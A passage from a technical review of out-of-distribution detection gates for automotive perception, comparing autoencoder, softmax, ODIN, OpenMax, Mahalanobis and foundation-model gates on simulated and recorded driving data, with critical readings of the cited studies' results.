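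If a contrast rule detects the fog, engineers may prefer it to an autoencoder for that purpose, because the rule is very simple and the certification argument for a safety cage depends on a simple guard. They would still need another check for outliers with normal contrast.

### Why a gate may find fog familiar

A gate based on likelihood can fail badly on plain images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, on photographs of common objects such as dogs and lorries. The models gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on. A gate that used likelihood to measure familiarity would have ranked the house numbers as more familiar.

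*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced much of this failure to image complexity. Visually simple images got the highest likelihoods, even when they had nothing to do with the training data, and complex images tended to get the lowest. As a remedy, the paper proposed a score that accounts for each image's complexity.

A second explanation is that the most probable single image can differ from the images that usually occur. If 10,000 independent numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the most probable outcome is all zeros, with a density about e^5000 times that of a typical draw, yet nobody would ever see a draw close to it. Similarly, a plain image can have a very high likelihood and still be unlike any familiar frame. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick,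 Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical of familiar data, which also flags values that are too high. The test detected the outliers in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

Fog makes an image plainer by erasing distant detail, so it could lower the anomaly score. It also introduces colours that the decoder has not learned to produce, which raises the score. A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Let f be the share of fog light in the image, D the rebuilding error caused by fine detail in a clear frame, and C the error caused by the fog's colour when f = 1. If the two errors are independent and the fog is uniform, the total is:

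error = D × (1 − f)² + C × f²

In thin fog, the first term falls faster than the second rises, so the frame looks more familiar than a clear one. If C is ten times D, the error is higher than in clear weather once f exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. If the autoencoder reproduces the fog's colour fairly well, so that C equals D, the error is lower than in clear weather at every density short of total fog. The gate would then accept foggy frames more readily than clear ones.

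In the 2019 test, the colour effect presumably dominated because the fog was heavy and the autoencoder had been trained on nothing like it. A test at one density can't show what happens in thinner fog. Testers should plot the anomaly score against fog density and check whether the score dips.

### Three more gates, on simulated and real roads

Kratz compared three published detectors on the same simulated highway, fog and city scenes. All three use autoencoders, but they calculate the anomaly score differently. ALOCC trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell original images from rebuilt ones, and uses its output for the rebuilt image as the score. DSVDD trains the encoder to place familiar frames close to one point and scores each frame by its distance from that point. GPND estimates how probable a frame is under a model of the familiar images. Kratz also measured how much each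 autoencoder's rebuilt images differed from the originals.

He then repeated the comparison on the recorded DR(eye)VE drives, which the 2019 framework had listed but not used. His familiar set came from five sunny drives on highways or in the countryside. The outliers came from nine rainy drives in similar landscapes and three sunny drives downtown. Neither set was made up of tunnels, so the study leaves that case open. The AUROC values were:

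| Detector and score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real downtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, discriminator | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| ALOCC, rebuilding error | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| DSVDD, distance | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| DSVDD, rebuilding error | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |
| GPND, probability | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0.427 | 0.385 |
| GPND, rebuilding error | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.486 |

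On the simulated fog, the rebuilding error had an AUROC of 0.969 for one autoencoder, 0.516 for another and 0.330 for the third, ALOCC. Kratz gave the three almost the same architecture, so the difference probably came mainly from how he trained them. ALOCC usually had a lower error on a foggy frame than on a clear one, which would make sense if the loss of detail lowered the error more than the strange colour raised it. The perfect result from 2019 therefore applies to one particular gate and is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

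The GPND probability score failed in the opposite case: it ranked fog correctly but ranked nearly every city frame as more familiar than the highway. Reversing the score would raise the city AUROC to 0.979 and lower the fog AUROC to 0.045. As Kratz argued, such a score is unsafe because engineers don't know in advance whether the next outlier will raise or lower it. A gate that rejected both unusually low and unusually high scores, similar to the typicality test, might have rejected both the fog and the city frames.

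The simulation did not predict which gate would work best on real roads. ALOCC's discriminator performed best on the simulated images but no better than chance on the real ones, where it gave almost every frame the same value. Its area under the precision-recall curve for rain was still 0.748, compared with 0.5 for a random gate, probably because of how software draws the curve when scores are tied. If every frame gets the same score, the software draws a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.5 at full recall, and the area under that line is 0.75.

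Even the better results on real roads may be too favourable. Kratz took five frames a second from the five familiar drives and split them randomly between training, validation and testing, so most familiar test frames had a near copy in the training set. Kratz left out the much more varied BDD100K images because early trials suggested they would be even harder.

### A single vehicle on an empty highway

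Fog and city streets change most of an image, but a dangerous outlier may occupy only a small part of it. Mosin and colleagues at Volvo Cars, Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg studied this problem with an artificial task. They trained an autoencoder on 256 Pro-SiVIC frames of an empty highway and treated any vehicle as an outlier. The test set had 100 empty frames and 31 with vehicles.

The rebuilding error had an AUROC of 0.976. Most of the vehicles were yellow, and when the researchers recoloured the yellow ones grey, the AUROC fell to 0.947. When they converted all the images to greyscale and retrained the autoencoder, the AUROC fell to 0.727. One car's anomaly score dropped from 0.246 to 0.101 when it was changed from yellow to grey, although its shape and position stayed the same. The gate had relied heavily on colour, which is a weakness because grey cars on grey roads are common.

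A second score, which compares the frame's code with the codes of the training frames and ignores the rebuilt image, was more robust. Its AUROC was 0.954 on the original images and 0.871 in greyscale. It also did better on the hardest outliers. When the threshold was low enough to catch every vehicle, it wrongly rejected 13% of the empty frames, compared with 61% for the rebuilding error. At a slightly higher threshold, the rebuilding error caught 30 of the 31 vehicle frames and wrongly rejected only 5% of the empty ones, so catching the last vehicle frame raised its false positives from 5% to 61%.

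Small design choices mattered as much as they had in Kratz's thesis. On images from the CARLA simulator, the rebuilding error of a larger autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.993. Without skip connections, which pass detail from the encoder directly to the decoder, the AUROC was about 0.33, so frames with vehicles usually scored as more familiar than empty ones. On real images from KITTI, a set recorded in and around Karlsruhe, a pilot study gave AUROCs of 0.613 for the rebuilding error and 0.471 for the code, close to chance. The pilot had only 266 training images and 31 vehicle frames, so the low scores could have come from the real scenery or from the shortage of data.

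The greyscale experiment suggests an easy way to check the 2019 result. Removing the colour from the highway, fog and city frames and retraining the gate would show how much of the gap between them came from colour alone.

### SMIRK: a gate in a safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) put an autoencoder gate into a complete driving function. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. A YOLOv5 network detects pedestrians and draws boxes around them, and the gate checks for input unlike the training data. The team published SMIRK with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

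Henriksson explains in his thesis that a gate for an object detector can treat each box as a separate input, rejecting some and accepting others. Rejecting a box can stop the car from braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, but it can't recover a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes SMIRK during its development, nevertheless presented the gate as protection against missed pedestrians. By 2022, the gate's main task was to prevent false braking, which better matches what it can do.

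The gate can also make the system miss pedestrians. If YOLOv5 detects 95% of pedestrians and the gate wrongly rejects 2% of those detections, the system responds to only 93.1% of pedestrians. Rejecting a familiar frame in a highway pilot triggers a fallback that may be safe, but rejecting a correct box in SMIRK cancels the braking, so the driver has to notice the pedestrian.

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole system, derive requirements for the component from it, and attach test results as evidence that the component meets them. They test the trained model on data that had no influence on its training, then test the complete system in its operational design domain. The full argument for SMIRK uses 34 pieces of evidence.

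Borg and colleagues classify the gate as run-time error detection, which supplements a careful design specification and a transparent implementation. In this kind of argument, the gate's test results support only the claim that it rejects input unlike the training data. Showing that the car then brakes when it should requires tests of the whole system. Using separation results this way is sounder than treating a high AUROC as proof of safety.

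Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK, but they deliberately kept SMIRK's operational design domain minimal. They also warn that simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, which show no pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, whereas a real street may have shop-window dummies, statues and life-size posters of people. The evidence is therefore weakest for false braking, the hazard the gate is mainly meant to reduce.

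## Experiments on the classifier: the same gate on different networks

An autoencoder gate calculates its anomaly score from the raw image, so its scores stay the same when engineers replace the perception network. Many other gates use the perception network's output instead. They need little extra software, but any change to the network changes their scores. Henriksson and colleagues tested three such gates on networks that classify small photographs, which let them compare dozens of trained networks.

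### The softmax gate

The softmax gate's anomaly score is 1 minus the network's largest softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used this probability to find familiar images that the network mislabels and, as a separate task, to find outliers.

They showed that confidence can be a poor estimate of the probability of being right and still rank images well. Their CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 5% of the test images, with an average confidence of 80% on those errors. But its confidence was usually higher when it was right, and the AUROC was 93% for detecting errors, 95% for detecting photographs of scenes and 97% for detecting random noise. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, these values fell to 87%, 91% and 88%.

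Softmax exaggerates small differences because it uses an exponential. With two classes, increasing the gap between the raw scores from 2 to 4 raises the confidence from 88% to 98%. One network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on noise.

### ODIN

ODIN modifies the softmax score in two ways. It first divides each raw score f by a number T, called the temperature:

S(x; T) = the largest value of exp(f_i / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

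Ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* gives an example with T = 1,000, at which every class gets almost the same probability. The top probability then depends on how far the top raw score lies above the average of all the raw scores, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the gap between the top score and the runner-up.

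Suppose a photograph of a lorry has raw scores of 12 for lorry, 8 for car and 0 for pedestrian, and a noise image has 5, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the noise gets a higher confidence than the photograph, 98.7% against 98.2%, because the photograph's high car score lowers the confidence in "lorry". At T = 1,000, the photograph correctly gets the higher confidence, 33.51% against 33.44%.

ODIN then alters the image slightly:

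x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ describes how the score S responds to each pixel value. ODIN moves every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S, runs the network again on the changed image x̃ and uses 1 − S(x̃; T) as the anomaly score. The change tends to raise S more for familiar images than for outliers. A car would have to calculate a gradient and run the network twice for every frame.

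With a DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the share of Tiny ImageNet images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% when the gate accepted 95% of the familiar images. However, the researchers chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each outlier set. They reported that the choice of outliers used for tuning hardly mattered, but engineers would need to confirm that for their own network.

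### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. It compares all of an image's raw scores with the pattern typical of each class. A photograph of one kind of shark, for instance, usually raises the scores for other sharks too. The method has five steps:

1. For each class j, average the raw scores of all training images that the network labels correctly. This gives a typical pattern μ_j.
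2. Measure how far each of those images lies from μ_j, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve is F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j), where τ, λ and κ set its position, scale and shape. F is near 0 at ordinary distances and near 1 at extreme ones.
3. For a new image, take the α classes with the highest raw scores v_j. Multiply the score of the class ranked i by ω_j = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F_j(d_j).
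4. Give the removed amount, Σ v_j × (1 − ω_j), to the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. Reject the image if the unknown class comes first or if the top probability is below a limit.

The formula printed in the paper has the exponential term where step 3 has F. This is presumably a mistake, because that formula would shrink the scores of typical images and leave those of outliers unchanged. To match the surrounding text, the term should be F, the Weibull distribution function.

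In the frame with raw scores of 4 for lorry, 1 for car and 0 for pedestrian, softmax gave lorry a confidence of 93.6%. If α = 3 and F = 0.9 for both lorry and car, the lorry score shrinks to 1.6, the car score shrinks to 0.7, and the unknown class receives a score of 2.7. The unknown class then has a probability of 65%, compared with 22% for lorry, so the gate rejects the frame.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax gate with the best threshold. It performed poorly on unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as another species of shark.

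### The softmax gate on VGG16

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax gate on VGG16 with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images. The AUROC was 0.857, but the system regained its original accuracy only at 22.6% coverage, compared with 50% for a perfect outlier detector. At that point the gate accepted about 4,500 of the 20,000 images, so it rejected at least about 55% of the familiar ones.

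Some of the most confident predictions were still wrong, which Henriksson and colleagues took as a sign that softmax confidence doesn't reflect the true chance of being correct. Correcting the confidence values with a fixed increasing function wouldn't help, because the images would stay in the same order of confidence.

### Four networks, three gates and three kinds of outlier

For their 2022 study, Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings: VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two Wide ResNets, WRN-28 and WRN-40. They tested all three gates on each, with Tiny ImageNet, house numbers and random noise as outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, every AUROC was between 83% and 89%. The other two sets gave these values, in per cent:

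| Network | House numbers: softmax | ODIN | OpenMax | Noise: softmax | ODIN | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| VGG16 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 85.4 | 33.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| WRN-28 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 97.7 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| WRN-40 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 |

ODIN's AUROC on noise was 95.45% with DenseNet-121 but 5.51% with VGG16, where it scored noise as more familiar than real photographs. Rejecting 95% of the noise with VGG16 would also have rejected 99.8% of the familiar images. With WRN-28, ODIN was the best of the three gates on noise and the worst on house numbers.

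The noise may have been an unusually hard case for VGG16. Its pixel values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If they were not clipped, about 62% would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Hein and colleagues' proof concerns such extreme inputs. But the other three networks did much better on noise from the same distribution.

OpenMax should detect noise that produces strange patterns of raw scores, so its 6.0% on VGG16 is surprising. This may be because Henriksson and colleagues calculated the anomaly score by subtracting the largest probability from 1. Their algorithm does not specify whether the largest probability can be that of the unknown class. If it can, an image with a 99% probability of being unknown gets an anomaly score of only 0.01. They themselves attribute OpenMax's generally modest results to its designers optimising it for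 one threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds.

The ranking of the gates also changed between studies. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, a second 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues, used only Tiny ImageNet as outliers and found that OpenMax had a higher AUROC than softmax on five of six trained networks. In the 2022 study, OpenMax had a lower AUROC than softmax on all four networks. ODIN's advantage over softmax was also smaller in 2022 than in the original ODIN paper. On resized Tiny ImageNet images, the ODIN paper reported AUROCs of 98.5% for ODIN and 94.1% for softmax with its DenseNet, while the 2022 study found 87.4% and 86.7% with DenseNet-121. One likely reason is that Henriksson and colleagues chose a single setting of T and ε for all three outlier sets.

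The 2022 coverage figures may be unreliable. For DenseNet-121 with the softmax gate and Tiny ImageNet, the reported coverage at the original accuracy is 38%, or about 7,600 images. If the network was about 95% accurate, at most 380 of those could be outliers. The gate would then have caught at least 96% of the outliers while rejecting at most 28% of the familiar images. But in the same results table, the gate rejects 57% of the familiar images when it catches 95% of the outliers. The two figures can't both be right if every accepted outlier counts as an error. The 2019 coverage of 22.6% does not have this conflict.

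### The same network at different stages of training

In 2022, Henriksson and colleagues also saved each network after every tenth epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training images). Adding the most accurate version gave them 21 versions of each network. On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose almost in a straight line with accuracy. On house numbers, only the worst results improved steadily, and on noise there was no clear pattern.

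Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Among versions above 95% accuracy, a gate that caught 95% of Tiny ImageNet images also rejected between 45% and 72% of familiar images. Poor tuning could explain some of this variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but the softmax gate, which has nothing to tune, also varied.

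More training could also make a gate worse. VGG16 did not fail on noise while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%, but later, more accurate versions did. Henriksson and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images. They suggested that the noise results in general might be scattered because they drew new noise for each experiment. This is unlikely, because with 10,000 images in each of the two sets compared, chance would rarely move the AUROC by more than one percentage point.

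In the second 2019 study, varying the learning rate (the size of the training steps) raised VGG16's accuracy from 91.2% to 92.0% but lowered the softmax gate's AUROC from 0.845 to 0.814. The same change to DenseNet raised both accuracy and AUROC. The most accurate versions also had more misses. If the two columns in that study's table are indeed swapped, the share of outliers that looked more familiar than 95% of the familiar images rose from 0.15% to 1.05% on VGG16.

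### Retesting after an update

Testers should retest a gate that relies on the classifier whenever the classifier's weights change, even if its accuracy stays the same. They can run stored familiar and outlier frames through the new network instead of filming new drives. Before this test, they should refit OpenMax's curves or check ODIN's settings, then reset the threshold using separate familiar frames. They should also retest after updates that compress the network or change how the software resizes images, because these may shift the scores.

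The results should list each kind of outlier separately. Nobody would have noticed ODIN's failure on VGG16 with only the two photograph sets. Engineers who use the gate's performance to choose between new versions of a network also need additional outliers, not used in that choice, for the final test.

After an update, the classifier may misclassify different frames, so testers have to measure again how many errors the gate removes, even if the gate reads only the raw image.

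### What small photographs can show about driving

Small photographs are suitable for testing whether a gate depends on the network, because training 84 versions of a road-scene network would take far more computation. One clear failure is enough to disprove the idea that a gate tested on one classifier will work on another. The VGG16 result is such a failure, although it came from pure noise, which a working camera never produces.

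The error rates on CIFAR-10 don't apply to road scenes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and shows one object that fills most of it. A camera frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has about 2,000 times as many and may contain dozens of objects. The car's network produces a confidence for every box or pixel, and engineers must decide how to combine these into one anomaly score. If they average pixel scores that range from 0 to 1, an unknown object that covers 0.5% of the frame can raise the result by at most 0.005. If they use the highest pixel score, a single uncertain edge can cause the system to reject the whole frame.

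Tiny ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10, so it is reasonable for the gate to accept some of its images. Road outliers, such as a familiar lorry in thin fog, can be similarly close to the training data. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that gates added to a trained network often stop improving when outliers resemble the known classes.

Softmax confidence is also less reliable when a network has many similar classes. A clear photograph with raw scores of 10 for both "lorry" and "van" gets a confidence of about 50%, while a vague shape with scores of 3 and 0 gets 95%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed using the largest raw score instead, which correctly ranks the photograph above the shape. This method outperformed softmax on two large photograph collections, ImageNet and Places365.

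### Later gates and comparisons

*SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) presents a gate built specifically to catch misclassified familiar images. For each class, the gate records the distribution of activity in the network's layers on correctly labelled images, and rejects a new image whose activity lies too far from that distribution. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was 98% accurate, the gate caught 117 of 196 errors and rejected 526 correct outputs (5.4%), or about 4.5 for each error caught.

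The gate's statistical threshold was unreliable. One version, which assumed normally distributed activity, should have rejected 5% of correct outputs but rejected 23%. On CIFAR-10, with a simple classifier that was only 49% accurate, the gate did about as well as random guessing. This fits the Swedish finding that gates usually work better with better classifiers. Johnsen and Remonato reported no results for a softmax gate, so it is unclear how much the extra calculations help.

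A newer gate, MACS, combines information from several layers into one score for detecting errors, outliers and deliberately manipulated images. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) report better results than leading alternatives with a fraction of the computation. They tested it on VGG16 and a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. Two networks are too few to show that MACS avoids the dependence on the network found in Sweden.

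*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the most direct recent test of that dependence, compared gates on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different procedures. The pairing of gate and network accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of gate or network alone. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the comparison covered 21 gates and eight outlier sets, and no gate was best for every training procedure. These networks classify ImageNet photographs, so the Swedish finding isn't limited to tiny images or to VGG16.

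The softmax gate remains competitive at catching a classifier's errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations rarely found more elaborate scores to be better than softmax and similarly simple ones. Researchers still use all three gates as baselines, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). A better network may help more than a better formula when outliers are close to the training data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites work by Fort and colleagues in which strong pretraining greatly improved the detection of such outliers.

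*SABRE* (2026) points out that researchers often assume a gate's benchmark result will hold in service. *A Systematic Analysis* tries to choose gates without that assumption. It measures how a trained network arranges its classes internally and uses the measurements to predict which gates will suit that network. Such predictions could shorten the list of gates to try after a network update, but engineers would still have to test the chosen gate on the new network.

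## Recorded road images: gates tested on other places and weather

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the gate accepted or rejected a whole image because the classifier gave each image one label. A network that labels the parts of a street image can label the lorry ahead correctly but mislabel the verge beside it. In 2023, Henriksson and colleagues therefore built a gate that accepts or rejects each pixel separately, and tested it on recorded street images from data sets that the perception networks had not been trained on.

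### A distance for every pixel

The networks perform semantic segmentation, which means they assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or lorry. Each pixel gets a probability for every class. A softmax gate would use only the largest one. The gate built by Henriksson and colleagues compares all 19 probabilities with the usual pattern for the predicted class.

To learn those patterns, they ran the Cityscapes training images through each network and collected up to a million correctly labelled pixels per class. For each class c, they calculated the mean output μ_c and the covariance matrix S_c, which records how much each probability varies and how the probabilities vary together. If a new pixel has output o and predicted class c, its anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

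D = √((o − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)ᵀ)

The gate accepts the pixel if D is below the threshold. The distance is "class-conditional" because a pixel labelled "lorry" is compared only with other lorry pixels.

If the probabilities vary independently, D is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from the mean, with each difference first divided by its usual spread. For example, lorry pixels might typically have probabilities of 0.90 for lorry, 0.06 for car and 0.001 for pole, with spreads of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.002. A new pixel with 0.85, 0.10 and 0.001 has a distance of √(1² + 1² + 0²), or about 1.4. Another with 0.85, 0.06 and 0.041 has a distance of √(1² + 0² + 20²), or about 20. A softmax gate would give both pixels the same score, but the Mahalanobis gate rates the second as much more unusual because the network rarely confuses lorries with poles.

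The gate still depends entirely on the network's output. If fog leads the network to label part of a lorry as road, with the usual probabilities for road, the distance is small and the gate accepts the error.

### Three networks and an assumed safety requirement

Henriksson and colleagues tested PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on the compact MobileNet-v2 and the other on the larger ResNet-101. All three networks were trained only on Cityscapes. The test images came from KITTI-360, BDD100K and A2D2, a set that Audi recorded in south-east Germany.

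They measured accuracy by overlap (intersection over union). For each class, this is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to it, are assigned to it, or both. The overlap score is the average over the classes, and risk is 1 minus that score.

This risk can be much higher than the share of wrong pixels. Suppose an image has 980 road pixels and 20 pole pixels, and the network labels half of the pole pixels as road. Only 1% of the pixels are wrong, but the overlap is 99% for road and 50% for pole. The average is 74.5%, so the risk is 25.5%.

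As an example of a safety requirement, Henriksson and colleagues assumed that risk must not exceed 15% and that the gate must accept at least 50% of the labelled pixels. The table gives each network's overlap without the gate, followed by the coverage at 15% risk:

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5%; 99.2% | 80.1%; 98.2% | 81.0%; 98.7% |
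| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8%; 86.2% | 70.9%; 46.4% | 74.7%; 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 59.4%; 0.27% | 52.8%; 0.01% | 68.8%; 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9%; 0.08% | 47.6%; 0.06% | 57.5%; 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1%; 0.16% | 42.0%; 0.01% | 57.3%; 0.07% |

Two of the three networks met the requirement on KITTI-360 validation, and none did on A2D2 or BDD100K. On BDD100K's American images, PSPNet's coverage of 0.08% leaves too little of the scene labelled for a car to drive. It amounts to about 740 of the 921,600 pixels in a frame, or a 27-by-27 patch.

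The network made more errors on the American streets, and the gate was worse at detecting them. With PSPNet, the gate's AUC was 0.89 on Cityscapes validation and 0.63 on the American images. This AUC presumably measures how well the distance separates wrong pixels from correct ones, since it was also high on the Cityscapes training images, which contain no outliers.

Results on familiar images were a poor guide for choosing a network. PSPNet had the best overlap on Cityscapes, but DeepLab with ResNet was best on every other set, by about ten percentage points on the American images.

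### Did the gate drastically reduce risk?

According to the study's abstract, the gate can drastically reduce risk, even on unseen data sets, and some results support this. On KITTI-360 validation, PSPNet's risk fell from about 27% to 15% when the gate rejected 14% of the pixels. On A2D2, the risk of DeepLab with ResNet fell from about 31% to 15.2%, but the gate had to reject half of the pixels. These comparisons are approximate because the risk curves average per-image results, which can give a different starting risk.

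The claim is too strong for BDD100K, where even the best network had a risk of 28.6%, nearly twice the limit, after half of the pixels were rejected. With PSPNet, risk rose on several data sets as the gate became stricter, so the gate was discarding correct pixels faster than wrong ones. Henriksson and colleagues took this as a sign of overconfidence and suggested that a safety requirement could forbid such increases.

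The distance formula may also contribute, because it penalises unusually high confidence as well as low confidence. If most correct road pixels have a probability of 0.999 but a few doubtful ones pull the mean down to 0.97, a very strict gate keeps pixels near 0.97 and rejects the most confident ones. A softmax gate would keep those confident pixels, so running one on the same outputs would show whether the formula or the network was responsible. The study did not report this comparison.

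Another reason for caution is that Henriksson and colleagues set thresholds separately for each image, trying 60 values spaced between that image's smallest and largest distances. If the distances range from 0 to 20 in one image and from 0 to 100 in another, the middle threshold is 10 in the first and 50 in the second. A car needs one threshold for all images. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledged that their method is infeasible in a moving car and said it shows the gate's best performance. A fixed threshold might also behave differently, for example by rejecting every pixel of a very strange image.

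### Place, camera or labels?

The camera and labelling rules changed along with the place, but some comparisons within the study help separate their effects. KITTI-360 and A2D2 both come from Germany, but only KITTI-360 based its labels on those of Cityscapes, and all three networks did better on KITTI-360. A2D2 labels cobblestones separately from ordinary road surfaces, for instance, and a better gate wouldn't remove that mismatch with Cityscapes.

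Labels explain the BDD100K results less easily, because its classes match the 19 in Cityscapes. Its cameras are a plausible cause, since some don't point straight ahead. Overlap was less than two points lower on the Israeli images than on the American ones for PSPNet and DeepLab with ResNet, but 5.6 points lower for DeepLab with MobileNet. Something shared across BDD100K may therefore matter more than the country, though the Israeli set has only 362 images.

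Henriksson and colleagues call a whole data set familiar if some threshold meets the safety requirement. By this definition, KITTI-360 validation is familiar to PSPNet but an outlier set for DeepLab with MobileNet. A2D2 would become familiar to DeepLab with ResNet if the risk limit rose from 15% to 15.24%. The definition helps decide where a particular network may operate, but a gate can't use it to detect whether the next image is unfamiliar.

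### Gates built on foundation models

In 2025, Keser and colleagues scored whole images without using the perception network. Their gates use vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images. The model's image encoder turns each camera frame into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that describes the frame's content and appearance. The gate learns how these vectors are distributed for familiar images and rejects a new image if its vector is improbable under that distribution.

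The simplest version averages the familiar vectors and measures how closely a new vector points in the same direction. A Gaussian mixture model instead describes the familiar vectors as several clusters:

p(f) = Σ_k π_k × N(f; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here f is the feature vector and N is a normal distribution. Each cluster k has a weight π_k, a centre μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k. An image can count as familiar if it resembles any one cluster, even if it is far from the overall average.

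A normalizing flow is more flexible. It is a network that learns a reversible transformation g, which turns familiar vectors into something close to draws from a standard normal distribution. The density is then:

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J(f)|

J contains the derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for any stretching or squeezing by g. If a single feature has a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 in familiar images, a suitable transformation is g(f) = (f − 5)/2. The density is 0.20 at f = 5 and 0.0022 at f = 11, so a frame with a feature value of 11 is about 90 times less probable than one at 5.

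The best gate overall used the encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in images from text descriptions. The table compares it with a gate based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Both gates use normalizing flows and a threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images.

| Change from the familiar images | Outliers missed, Grounding DINO | Outliers missed, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
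| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Unusual objects painted into images | 2% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% |

The gap between synthetic and real rain exists partly because many of the real images show wet roads after the rain has stopped. CLIP's gate did better than Grounding DINO's on real rain but much worse at night, so engineers would need to know which conditions matter most before choosing between the two gates.

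Small differences in the real-weather rows may be due to chance, because each condition has only about 100 images. *Semantic Prism* (2026), which tested segmentation networks on the same ACDC validation images, counts 406 in total. The difference between 8% and 4% in fog is therefore about four images. For the 35% of rain images missed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 44% if the images are independent, and wider if they are positively correlated.

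### What the broad training adds

Keser and colleagues also tested gates that use a Cityscapes segmentation network directly. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.56 on real obstacles and 0.59 on dense synthetic fog, both close to chance. GradNorm, which measures the size of the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 0.98 on the fog but 0.45 on the painted objects. Most of these methods were designed for classifiers with one output per image, so having to combine scores from every pixel may have put them at a disadvantage.

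The encoder's training also mattered. An encoder with the same basic architecture as Grounding DINO's, but trained only on ImageNet, gave a gate that missed 5% of the synthetic rain images and 53% of the painted objects. Broad training seems to have helped most with unusual objects. Encoders from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes did worst, with AUROCs of at most 0.63 on synthetic rain. Their gates used the compressed code instead of the rebuilding error, so this isn't a direct test of the gate that worked perfectly on the simulated highway.

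Grounding DINO gives better results but runs more slowly. On a server graphics card, its encoder processed about 16 full-size frames a second, compared with about 64 for CLIP's smallest encoder. Grounding DINO's encoder would fall behind a camera that records 25 frames a second. Keser and colleagues suggest skipping frames or shrinking them. Skipping frames would delay some warnings, and shrinking them could hide small obstacles, so testers should measure detection again after either change.

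### Would rejecting the strangest images remove errors?

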